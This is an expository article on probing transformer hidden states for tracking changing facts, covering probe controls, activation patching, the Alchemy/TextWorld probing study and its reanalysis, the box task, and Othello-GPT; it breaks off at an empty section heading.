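# Probing transformer hidden states for changing facts and temporal relations

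## What it means to probe a model for a changing state

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network's internal activations carry. Researchers run a trained network on many inputs, store its activations, and train a small separate classifier, called the probe, to predict some property of the input from those activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to work on word vectors around 2015. Early probes mostly predicted grammatical properties, such as a word's part of speech or a sentence's tense.

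A newer line of research uses probes to study the situation a text describes. That situation can change as a key moves from a chest to a pocket, an account becomes locked, or one event follows another. The world state is the set of facts that hold at a given point in the text, and state tracking is working out those facts from a starting state and a series of changes. Probes can often recover such facts, but it is harder to determine whether the model keeps an updated record of the situation or only works out an answer when asked.

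Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a small network (the MLP) then transforms each vector on its own. Both add their result to the vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write one layer as

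$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the sum of the first two terms. The vector that one token has after one layer is a hidden state. A 40-layer model reading a 20-token story produces 800 of them, and a typical probe looks at one at a time.

### A story with a key in it

In the text "The key is in the box. Ana takes the key. Ana puts it in the drawer," the two facts worth following are where the key is and whether Ana takes it before she puts it in the drawer.

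| After the sentence | Location of the key | Taking precedes putting |
|---|---|---|
| The key is in the box. | box | unknown |
| Ana takes the key. | Ana | unknown |
| Ana puts it in the drawer. | drawer | true |

The second sentence does not mention the box, yet it makes "the key is in the box" false. The third uses "it" for the key. The labels describe the situation, so somebody has to work them out from the words. Unlike the location, the order relation has no value until both events have happened, and after that it never changes. If Ana takes the key first in every story of the dataset, a probe that always outputs "true" gets a perfect score on finished stories. The dataset therefore also needs stories in which she puts the key somewhere before she takes it.

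To build the dataset, a researcher generates a few thousand variants with other people, objects, containers and numbers of moves. The program that generates the stories also records where everything is, so nobody has to label the data by hand. The researcher runs each story through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and saves the hidden state from one chosen layer at the full stop of every sentence, along with its label. The story about the key contributes three rows to the location dataset, with vectors labelled "box", "Ana" and "drawer".

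A linear probe is the simplest classifier that can be trained on such rows:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state and $W$ is a matrix with one row per possible location. Each row holds a weight for every component of $h$. To score a location, the probe multiplies each component by its weight, sums the results and adds an offset from $b$. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ until the correct locations get high probability. With 20 locations and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, $W$ has 81,920 weights, which is far fewer than a language model has but more than enough to memorise a small dataset.

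For this reason the researcher scores the probe on rows it was not trained on, and has to split the rows by document. The three vectors from the key story come from the same words and resemble one another closely. If two are in the training set and one is in the test set, the probe may do well by recognising the story. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with the same problem in chains of reasoning by dividing the questions into five groups and scoring each group with a probe trained on the other four.

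### Which token to read

The choice of token matters as much as the choice of layer, because a token's hidden state can reflect only the tokens that attention lets it draw on. Most current language models are decoders, in which each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced T5, describes this "causal masking" as a drawback because it needlessly limits the representation of earlier text. In an encoder, which has no such mask, every token can draw on the whole text.

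In a decoder, the hidden states at the first "key" in the story depend only on the words "The key". They are the same whether Ana later puts the key in the drawer or throws it in a river, so no probe can read the final location from them. A probe can only predict it from how often keys end up in drawers. In an encoder, the same token's hidden states can carry the final location. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) reports probes that read final states from first mentions in the encoders of BART and T5.

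An encoder has access to the last sentence while it processes the first, so a correct probe result at the first "key" cannot show that the model updated its state as the text progressed. A decoder is better for testing this, and the natural places to probe it are the full stops, where the sentence has fully described a change and the model does not yet have access to the next sentence. Many experiments instead probe at the very end, after a prompt such as "The key is in the", when the model has the question as well as the story.

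### Decodable, tracked, used

Three different claims can hide behind a sentence like "the model represents where the key is".

The weakest claim is that the location is decodable, meaning a probe can predict it from a hidden state. Good accuracy on unseen stories supports this if the probe clearly beats the controls described below.

A stronger claim is that the model tracks the location incrementally, computing it as it processes the text. Evidence for this has to come from positions before the question. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, note that a decoder has no information about which container a question will concern until the question arrives, so a running record would have to cover all the objects. If the model keeps such a record, a probe should be able to recover the locations of the key, the coin and the letter after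 every sentence.

Even then, the model might work out the location afresh at each full stop without using its earlier result, because attention can look back over the whole story. To test this, a researcher can alter the hidden state at an earlier full stop and see whether the later readout changes to match. The story about the key is a poor test because its last sentence names the new location. "Ana empties the box into the drawer" would be a better last sentence, because then the key ends up in the drawer only if it was in the box before.

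The remaining claim is that the model uses the decodable location to produce its output. Probe accuracy cannot establish this, because the probe is separate from the model and may read information in the hidden state that no later layer uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists a closely related mistake among the field's standard errors: treating the fact that a concept is linearly decodable as evidence that the network computes it.

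Cases where model and probe disagree show how easily the claims come apart. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked at trials on which a model gave the wrong value. In one setting a linear probe on the final layer still picked the right value 73.9% of the time, where chance was about 2%. The paper takes this as support for the view that the value was present but not used. That may be right, but the comparison is not quite fair to the model, since the probe has had training on exactly this task. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) ran a check for this on the model Pythia-1.4B, fitting one decoder to the final hidden state and another to the model's own scores for the candidate answers. Late in the model's training, on trials the model got wrong, it could detect no advantage for the hidden state. So a gap between the probe and the model's top answer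 does not by itself show that information gets lost on the way out. (The test covered one training run and one held-out template, so it is a warning more than a general result.)

Steering can also work where probes fail, so a failed probe is only weak evidence that the model lacks the information. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites experiments in which adding a vector to the activations steered a model's output in 5 of 72 combinations of task and model where three different readout methods had all failed to decode the answer.

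### What a good score has to beat

Suppose the location probe gets 85% on unseen stories. To interpret that score, we need to know what a probe could score without the information it is meant to detect.

The simplest baseline always guesses the most common label, so it scores 60% if 60% of the labels are "drawer". A second baseline assumes that nothing changed and gives every object its starting location. This baseline matters more in state tracking than elsewhere because most objects in most stories stay put. With ten objects and one move, it is right for nine of the ten. A study that pools moved and unmoved objects can therefore report high accuracy when it has shown only that the model retains the starting locations.

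A text-only classifier uses the words, or some crude feature of them, but not the model's activations. In the key story, the rule "name the last container mentioned" gives the right final answer without any tracking. A researcher can make this rule less reliable by adding sentences like "Ana opens the cupboard", and can test for subtler rules by training a classifier on the words without their order. Even text length can help predict the label. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) probed for whether a model was about to write a correct program and reached an AUC (a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.881. Prompt length alone reached 0.657. The study also tested a version of the probe on hidden states after subtracting whatever length could linearly predict.

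An untrained network is a copy of the model with random weights. Each word still has its own vector and attention still mixes the vectors, so the hidden state at a full stop holds some scrambled information about the sentence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained sentiment probes on every layer of the encoder BERT and on 100 copies with fresh random weights. Every layer of the real model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. The paper adds that this does not mean the other layers lack the information, since much of it is already in the word vectors. Comparing a model with its random copies measures how much training added. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2021)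 attributes the good scores of random networks to overfitting. When the probe's complexity was chosen separately for each representation, random representations did not beat trained ones in any of 28 tasks.

The last standard control replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which a probe can reproduce only by memorising which tag goes with which word. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

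| Probe | Real parts of speech | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe gained a tenth of a point on grammar and more than twenty points on memorising. This is the main argument for linear probes. Belinkov reports the opposing view that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation contains, and Immer and colleagues found that the best probe varies with the task and the representation. A linear probe is also attractive for state tracking because it has little capacity to do the tracking itself.

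Belinkov also notes that arbitrary tags suit properties of single words and are harder to adapt to anything larger. For the key story, one could assign each object a fixed random location (keys always "in the bag", coins always "in the drawer") and measure how well the probe learns these pairings. Randomised labels are still a useful control on recent models. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a probe detected the correct answer in 27.2–30.8% of the cases where a model had failed to give it. A probe trained on randomised labels flagged 10.0–14.9%, so a good part of the first result would have appeared even without meaningful labels.

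### Changing the hidden state

Controls can firmly support the claim that information is decodable from a hidden state. To show that the model uses that information, researchers change the hidden state and observe the effect on the output. Barez and colleagues recommend using successful probes to generate hypotheses and testing them with such interventions, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives the same advice.

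Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Let the clean story be the one about the drawer, and let a second story end with "Ana puts it in the bag." Both continue with "The key is in the". The researcher runs the second story but overwrites the hidden state at one token and one layer with its counterpart from the clean run, then checks whether the model moves from "bag" towards "drawer". Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, measure the effect with the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the other answer, here $LD = \log p(\text{drawer}) - \log p(\text{bag})$, scaled so that 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration:

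$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{bag story}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{bag story}}}$$

If $LD$ is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the bag story and 1.5 after the patch, the result is 4.5/6, or 0.75.

Patching the hidden state at the word "drawer" would do little more than swap the word, so it helps to patch at a later token, such as the full stop. A whole hidden state carries much more than the key's location, so it also helps to copy only the part that lies along the probe's directions, the rows of $W$, which tests what the probe found. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends patching unrelated states too, as a control.

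Erasure works the other way round and removes what the probe reads. For a probe with a single direction $w$, the edited hidden state is

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

This subtracts the part of $h$ that points along $w$ and leaves the rest unchanged. With $h = (3, 4)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$, and the probe now gives every input the same score. A new probe may find the same information along another direction, so researchers often repeat the training and erasing. If the model then starts to get the location of keys wrong, it was relying on something in the erased directions, though erasure can also damage information other than the target.

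If the edit has no effect, the conclusion is less clear, because the model may hold the location in more than one place. In a decoder, the final token can still attend to the word "drawer" after an edit at the last full stop, and recover the location from there. The evidence from grammar is also mixed. Belinkov describes one study in which probe-guided edits improved a model's handling of singular and plural verbs, and another in which erasing highly decodable properties did not necessarily hurt performance much.

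*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) stresses that the outcome of patching depends on the choice of prompts, the size of the patched piece and the measure of success, and that a positive result shows a contribution under one setup rather than the model's whole method. The position of the patch also matters. A patch at the final token, after the question, can show that the model uses the location, but not when it worked the location out. To learn that, the researcher has to intervene at a full stop before the question.

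## The first readout of entity states, and the reanalysis that questioned it

In 2021 Li and colleagues trained linear probes on BART and T5, two encoder-decoder transformers, in an influential early attempt to read a changing world state out of pretrained language models. They concluded that the encoders represent entities and situations, and that these representations change as a text goes on. Two years later another team reanalyzed the probe's answers and found that nearly all the correct ones concerned objects whose final state could be determined with little or no tracking.

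### Information states and two small worlds

The probing target in the 2021 study comes from dynamic semantics, a branch of linguistics that treats the meaning of a sentence as the change it makes to what a listener knows. This knowledge, called the information state, is the set of all situations compatible with the text so far. Before the text begins, the set contains every logically possible situation. "The only thing in the chest is an old key" removes every situation in which the chest lacks the key or contains an apple, although the sentence never mentions apples. A proposition such as "the chest contains the apple" is true if it holds in all the remaining situations, false if it holds in none, and unknown otherwise. An information state can therefore be written as a list of propositions, each labeled true, false or unknown, and researchers can train a probe to predict the labels.

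The first dataset, Alchemy, describes seven beakers of coloured liquid. Each text states what every beaker contains, then gives human-written instructions to pour, drain or mix. A shortened example is "The first beaker has 2 yellow, the second beaker has 1 green, the third beaker has 3 red. Pour the third beaker into the second. Mix." After these steps, the first beaker still has 2 yellow, the second has 4 brown, and the third is empty. The contents of every beaker are always known because the text gives the full starting state.

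TextWorld, the second source of data, generates text adventure games in which a player walks between rooms, opens chests and picks things up. Li and colleagues took 4,000 transcripts from 79 game worlds for training and 500 from nine other worlds for testing. The game engine records every fact, but a player who has not entered the kitchen cannot know what is in it. The researchers therefore trained a separate copy of BART to predict the facts from transcripts and labeled facts "unknown" wherever that copy was unsure, so these labels partly reflect another network's confidence.

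Before probing, the researchers trained both models further on the texts alone, with no labels about beakers or chests. The training task was to predict either the next instruction or the next move and the game's response. They then froze the encoder and trained the probe on its output.

### The probe's three parts

The probes in the key example had one row of weights for each possible answer. This probe instead takes a proposition as input and classifies it, which requires three parts.

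The proposition embedder turns the proposition into an English sentence, such as "the second beaker has 4 brown", runs it through the same encoder and averages the resulting vectors. The localizer selects the hidden states to read. In Alchemy it averages the tokens of the beaker's *initial* description ("the second beaker has 1 green"), and in TextWorld it averages all mentions of the entity, or of both entities if the proposition is a relation. The classifier then compares the two vectors. For a beaker $b$ in Alchemy, it picks the volume $v$ and colour $c$ with the highest score:

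$$(\hat v, \hat c) = \arg\max_{v,c}\ \mathrm{embed}(b,v,c)\cdot\big(W\,\mathrm{loc}(b) + \beta\big)$$

Training adjusts only $W$ and $\beta$. In TextWorld the classifier has one matrix each for true, false and unknown, and it picks the label with the highest score $\mathrm{embed}^\top W_k\,\mathrm{loc} + \beta_k$.

The probe's accuracy depends heavily on the embedder. When Li and colleagues replaced the English sentences with a hand-built code for position, colour and amount, passed through a small trainable network, the share of beakers that the BART probe got right fell from 75.0% to 45.7%, well below the 62.7% achieved by assuming that no beaker ever changes. A likely reason is that the localizer reads the phrase "the second beaker has 1 green", and the embedder encodes that same phrase to represent the unchanged state. Matching a phrase to itself is easy, which would give the probe an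 advantage on every beaker that doesn't change.

### What the probe got right

The study reports entity accuracy, which counts an entity (or a pair of entities) as correct only if the probe labels all its propositions correctly, and whole-state accuracy, which requires this for every entity at once.

| Percent correct | Alchemy, entity | Alchemy, whole state | TextWorld, entity | TextWorld, whole state |
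|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main probe, BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| Main probe, T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| BART without the further training | 69.3 | 1.1 | 91.1 | 23.2 |
| T5 without the further training | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Further training only, no pretraining | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assume no change | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
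| Most frequent final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

Pretraining on general text contributes more than further training on the beaker and game data. Probing T5 without Alchemy training gives an entity accuracy within 1.5 points of the main probe's, while a network trained only on Alchemy does no better than assuming that nothing changes.

The whole-state scores in Alchemy are less impressive than they look. The no-change baseline scores zero almost by necessity, because an instruction normally changes at least one beaker. T5's 14.3% is about what its entity score of 75.5% would produce if its seven answers were independent ($0.755^7 \approx 0.14$), so it adds no evidence beyond the entity score.

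In an appendix, the researchers report training a full BART decoder, a much more powerful readout than the linear probe, to write out the final state from the encoder's hidden states. It got 53.5% of whole states right, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe. They suggest that some of the state may be encoded non-linearly. However, a decoder with several layers of attention has enough capacity to follow the instructions itself, so this result doesn't show whether the encoder had already computed the state or the decoder computed it afterwards. The same decoder got 0% when trained on a randomly initialised encoder, so it needed more than the scrambled version of the text that such an encoder produces.

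### Which mention holds the state

In Alchemy, the researchers trained a separate probe for each token of the initial description. Accuracy was highest on the tokens describing the beaker whose state was being predicted, especially its colour word. Probes trained on the description of a different beaker barely beat the 32.4% accuracy of always guessing the most common state. So the encoder links an instruction about a beaker to the words that introduced that beaker.

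The result is weaker in TextWorld. Li and colleagues paired each entity with a random other one and tried to read, for example, whether the chest was open from mentions of the old key. Entity accuracy fell only from 91.3% to 88.9% for BART and from 94.6% to 93.2% for T5. BART's whole-state accuracy stayed at 50.2%. Either each mention holds facts about many entities, or the probe can predict most facts without using the right mention. In both cases, the figures don't support the paper's heading that representations of entities are local to their mentions, at least as a general rule.

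Reading only the last mention of each entity worked better than reading only the first or averaging over all mentions. With T5, the probe recovered 58.6% of whole states correctly from the last mention and 51.5% from the first. With BART, it recovered 55.1% and 49.6%.

Relations were much harder to read out than attributes. With both entities available, the T5 probe got every attribute right in 98.5% of states but every relation in only 54.4%. Reading a relation from just one of its two entities gave 55.5%, so the mention of a key, for example, seems to carry some information about the chest it is in. For BART, adding the second entity raised the figure from 41.4% to 49.6%, but according to the appendix this gain may reflect the shorter list of candidate propositions for a pair than for a single entity. BART's probe mislabelled 1.2% of the propositions about what is inside what, but 11.8%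 of those about compass directions, such as the kitchen being east of the bedroom, even though the layout of the rooms was the same in every game.

### Splicing two encodings

Li and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the information the probe reads. They built two Alchemy texts with the same starting state, one ending with an instruction that drains all the liquid from one beaker (beaker 1) and the other with an instruction that drains another (beaker 2). They ran the encoder on both texts, then replaced the first text's hidden states for the initial description of beaker 2 with those from the second text. No real text produces this mixture. If the hidden states for a beaker's description encode its current state, the decoder should now treat both beakers as empty and avoid instructions that pour, drain or mix either one.

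| Input to the decoder | Fits both beakers being empty | Fits beaker 1 being empty | Fits beaker 2 being empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text, BART / T5 | 20.4 / 37.9 | 96.2 / 93.0 | 21.6 / 40.8 |
| Second text, BART / T5 | 16.1 / 29.1 | 24.1 / 37.9 | 87.7 / 87.2 |
| Spliced, BART / T5 | 57.7 / 75.4 | 86.7 / 86.8 | 64.8 / 84.5 |

The figures are percentages of the decoder's generated instructions. After the splice, T5's instructions were consistent with both beakers being empty about twice as often as before, and BART's nearly three times as often. The words "drain beaker 2" appear nowhere in the first text, so the effect must come through the few replaced hidden states. This is good evidence that those states carry information the decoder uses. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a survey of the debate about what such models represent, calls the result only "tentative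 evidence" for an approximate representation of state, because the generated instructions were not always consistent with it.

### Most of the cases were easy

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, asked which beakers the probe had been getting right. An instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% of the beakers in the test had the same contents as at the start. Another 24.9% had held some liquid and were now empty. A single instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" is often enough to determine that a beaker is empty, whatever it held before. For the remaining 12.4%, the answer depends on combining the starting contents with the changes, as with the second beaker in the example above, which ends up with 4 brown.

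| | Share of cases | Accuracy | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged or emptied | 87.6% | 86.8% | 76.0 points |
| All other changes | 12.4% | 3.1% | 0.4 points |
| Together | 100% | 76.4% | 76.4 points |

When combined, the two accuracies roughly match the reported total, which Kim and Schuster give as 75–76%. Almost none of that total comes from the cases that require tracking.

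The 2021 paper had already published part of the evidence. It reported the 62.7% baseline, and its appendix gives the BART probe's error rate as 13.3% on unchanged beakers and 44.6% on changed ones. By itself the second figure sounds respectable, since the probe was right about more than half of the beakers that changed. But changed beakers make up 37.3% of the cases, so 55.4% accuracy on them contributes about 20.7 points to the total, and by the reanalysis only about 0.4 of those can come from anything other than emptied beakers. The probe must have been right about roughly four in five of the emptied beakers and one in thirty of the rest. (This mixes two analyses that may not use the same model, so it is only approximate.)

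The BART probe's errors, also reported in that appendix, support the same conclusion. When the probe was wrong about a beaker, it always predicted either the unchanged starting contents (36.8% of errors) or an empty beaker (63.2%), although a beaker in this setup can have 210 different states. The probe seems to have used these two answers for nearly everything.

Kim and Schuster raise similar objections to the other two experiments. In TextWorld, many propositions have the same truth value in every game, and guessing the most common answer in the training data, without looking at the transcript, scores 88.5%. The original paper's most-frequent-state baseline scored 81.8%, and the reanalysis does not explain the difference. If 88.5% is comparable with the T5 probe's 96.9%, the probe still makes nearly three quarters fewer errors than the baseline, so I would not dismiss this result as completely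 as the one for Alchemy. But nobody has split the TextWorld score into easy and hard cases, as the reanalysis did for the beakers.

The reanalysis objects that, in the splicing experiment, the beaker whose hidden states were copied had always been drained. The experiment therefore shows that the word "drain" changes the hidden states of the correct beaker's description, and that the decoder responds to this change. It does not show that those hidden states would also encode "4 brown" after a pour and a mix. Testing this would require repeating the splice with instructions that do not give away the final state.

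The version of the reanalysis published at ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics, keeps these figures. Its acknowledgements thank Li for sharing model outputs and experimental details, and Andreas for discussions. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) accept the criticism in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, repeating that most of the reported accuracy came from trivial cases.

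The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the original one. The encoders' hidden states at the words that introduced a beaker encode whether an instruction has emptied it, and the decoders use this information. General pretraining accounts for much of this. The linear probe found almost nothing for changes that depend on the starting state as well as the instruction. BART and T5 may still encode the information needed for these changes, since a correct answer in Alchemy also requires arithmetic and knowing which colours make brown. Kim and Schuster leave open whether the setup or the models explain the result.

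### A second disagreement, from the model's own predictions

Toshniwal's doctoral thesis, *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), had examined the same Alchemy result through the model's outputs. If a model trained to predict the next instruction has a record of the beakers and uses it, it should rank instructions that can be carried out above those that can't. Toshniwal built 100 test items, each with some candidate instructions that were possible in the current state and some that were not, and checked whether the one BART ranked highest was possible. It was possible in 48% of the items, compared with 45.6% (± 4.7) for candidates picked at random. Yet the probe had read the correct contents of 75.0% of the beakers from this kind of model.

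With 100 items, the test could easily miss a small ability, but it should have detected a large one. The result seems to clash with the splicing experiment, where BART avoided the drained beaker 96.2% of the time. But that experiment only required the model to leave a single empty beaker alone, in machine-generated text with fixed phrasing, while this test counts every way in which an instruction can be impossible. A model that registers emptied beakers and little else could plausibly do well on the splicing experiment and badly on this test.

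This original model had learned only to produce instructions, so it could not be prompted for the state. Toshniwal therefore trained two new versions of BART that also learned to write out the contents of the beakers after a special marker. Prompted with the marker, the two versions gave the right contents for 92.2% and 90.1% of beakers, and they chose a possible instruction 70% and 74% of the time. Both state scores exceed the 87.6% share of trivial cases, so, assuming the same test texts, both versions must have got at least some of the hard cases right. BART can evidently learn to track beakers when it is trained directly to do so. Even with this training, the ability to state the contents was not perfectly linked to the ability to use them, since the version that was better at stating them was slightly worse at choosing the instruction.

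### In what sense the representations are dynamic

The 2021 paper describes its representations as dynamic, with updates when the text reports a change. In dynamic semantics, an update combines the old information state with one new sentence to produce a new information state. The encoders of BART and T5 do not update states this way. To get the state after the third instruction, the researchers ran the encoder on the starting description and all three instructions at once. To get the state after the fourth, they ran it again on the full longer text, with no access to the results of the first run.

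The probe in Alchemy also reads tokens from the opening description. These can reflect the later instructions only because the encoders in BART and T5 let tokens attend to later text. The readout is dynamic in the sense that it changes from one text to the next, but we cannot tell from the experiment whether the model tracks the beakers incrementally. In TextWorld, probing an entity's last mention works better than probing its first, but this does not settle the question either, because the encoder gives both mentions access to the whole transcript.

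### The box task

To replace Alchemy, Kim and Schuster designed a task that tests the model's answers instead of its hidden states. Each text gives the contents of seven boxes, followed by up to twelve operations that put objects into a box, remove them, or move them to another box. The model then completes a sentence such as "Box 6 contains". A program generates the texts from 100 everyday nouns, with at most three objects in a box. The test covers every box before the first operation and after each one, which makes 91 questions for a sequence of twelve operations.

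Four rules guided the design:

- The final states should not follow patterns that are common in ordinary text, as eggs in a bowl would.
- No single word or phrase should give away a state, as "drain" does in Alchemy.
- Any examples used for training or demonstration should share little vocabulary with the test.
- The model should not be able to solve a test item by slotting new nouns into an old one. No starting layout in the test, counted as the number of objects in each box, therefore occurs in training.

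The most useful change is in the scoring. Results are reported separately by the number of operations that have touched the box, so success on untouched boxes cannot hide failure on the rest. The baseline is also strong because it guesses only among objects mentioned in the same clause as the box.

In January 2023 the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, mostly repeated the starting contents. Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, did the same and scored close to zero on boxes whose contents had changed. The GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 consistently beat the baseline and was still right more than a quarter of the time after seven operations on the same box. Its accuracy fell only slightly when the two demonstrations in the prompt used entirely different objects and phrasing from the test.

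One variant adds the operation "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6", which names no objects, so the model has to track what is in Box 2. GPT-3.5 handled some of these texts correctly, but its accuracy fell quickly towards the baseline as the number of operations grew. An appendix in the published version adds GPT-4, which did considerably better on all variants, though its accuracy also fell with more operations.

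Kim and Schuster also trained T5-base, the model probed in the 2021 study, directly on the task. It became nearly perfect on new texts of the same kind. When trained only on texts with at most two operations, it still got more than 45% right on longer sequences. A T5 without pretraining, trained the same way, mostly answered that the box was empty. The pretrained model struggled with new phrasing and with the "contents" operation, which accounted for nearly all of its errors in that variant. So the 3.1% on the hard Alchemy cases does not reflect a limit of this architecture on short texts, although T5 may not have been doing the task before it was directly trained on it.

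### Does training on code help?

The models that succeeded without special training had also all been trained on a lot of program code. Among six GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, the three trained on code all outperformed the other three, and one of the code-trained models had received no training on human feedback. Kim and Schuster speculate that training on code rewards a model for tracking the values of variables. But OpenAI had published little about how these models differed.

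Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, repeated the comparison with open models, pairing each with a version its developers had trained further on code. The code training clearly helped Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters and DeepSeek with 7 billion, but brought only minor gains for the 7-billion Llama 2 and Gemma. Extra training on mathematics gave no consistent benefit. The best score on boxes with at least one operation was 64.9%, from a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama also trained to follow instructions.

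The first Llama model, with 7 billion parameters, shows why the separate scores are necessary. It got 97.9% of the untouched boxes right but 4.3% of the others, much like the Alchemy probe.

These pairs are more closely matched than any available for GPT-3, but the code versions were also trained on more tokens, between 500 billion and 2 trillion more in the clearest cases. No model in the comparison was trained on the same amount of additional ordinary text, so part of the gain could come from the amount of training rather than its content.

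Drożdż and Heilbron doubt that the box task measures the ability that matters. They argue that, for a person, following seven numbered boxes is closer to running a program than to understanding a story, and that training on code may help with this. They instead wrote short narratives in which somebody tidying a room moves up to four objects between up to four places, and compared the probabilities a model assigned to a correct and an incorrect continuation. People averaged 79.3% on a matching two-choice test. Pythia, a family of open models, reached that level at 410 million parameters and 89.6% at 12 billion. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, both with about 70 billion parameters, were close to perfect at every level of difficulty. Replacing the objects with nonsense words changed the models' scores by less than three points.

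This does not settle the question about code, because Pythia's training data contained some code. The stories are also easier to track. Every move names both the object and its destination, so a model can usually answer by finding the last place mentioned with the object. To answer a question about what a box contains, it must instead collect all the objects that have ended up there. The human participants had 40 seconds to read and 15 to answer, while a transformer can attend to the whole text when it answers.

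The published box-task results come from models that are now several generations old, so their scores should not be taken as limits on current models. Tang and colleagues describe pretrained transformers' ability on the benchmark as "non-trivial (but still limited)", and they examine the hidden states of decoders to find out how the models determine a box's contents.

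## Small transformers trained on games, programs and random processes

In Alchemy and TextWorld, it was hard to separate tracking from the effects of general pretraining, verbs that give away the answer, and facts that rarely change. Training small transformers from scratch on board-game moves, short programs or symbols from a random process avoids some of these problems. The software that generates or replays each sequence can supply the exact world state after every token. Because the models train only on these sequences, they cannot have learned about the task from ordinary text. Most of them are also decoders, so they compute the hidden state at the tenth move without access to the eleventh.

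### Othello and the choice of labels

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A legal move traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and all trapped discs change colour. A token such as "C5" names one square, but the move can change many others. Unlike in the key story, the latest token does not name most of what has changed.

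Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. A version trained without the quarter of possible games that open on C5 still had an error rate of only 0.02%, so memorisation cannot explain the result.

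The researchers then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the hidden state at the latest move. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 25% on a network with random weights. They concluded that the model represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) overturned that conclusion about a year later in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They probed the same model but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the current player.

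| Readout | Labels | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common state of each square at that point in the game | black, white, empty | 61.8 |
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| Nonlinear probe | black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

The choice of labels matters because a linear probe can fail to recover a disc's colour even when the hidden state linearly encodes whose disc it is and whose turn it is. For an occupied square, let $m = 1$ if the disc is mine and $-1$ if it is yours, and let $s = 1$ on black's turns and $-1$ on white's. The disc is black when $m$ and $s$ have the same sign, so its colour is the product $ms$. If the hidden state holds $m$ and $s$ along two separate directions, a linear probe can compute only a score of the form $\alpha m + \beta s + \gamma$, which must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones.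 The scores for the two black cases, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, add up to $2\gamma$, so $\gamma$ must be positive. The scores for the two white cases also add up to $2\gamma$, so $\gamma$ must be negative. No linear probe can satisfy both conditions, but a small nonlinear one can compute the product.

The linear probe's 75% accuracy fits this account. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that identified every occupied square but assigned colours at random would be about 76% accurate. The linear probe evidently recovered which squares were occupied but almost nothing about their colour.

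The problem also disappears if the researcher trains one probe on black's turns and another on white's, because $s$ is then constant. So a linear probe may fail only because the researcher has pooled positions at which the model uses different reference points. The same could happen with text if a model encodes that the key is with whoever acted last. A linear probe trained to name the person could then fail even though the information is there.

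*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends this work to other architectures, covering seven model families that include T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5. It reports solid performance in predicting one move ahead when the models had enough games to train on.

### Editing the board

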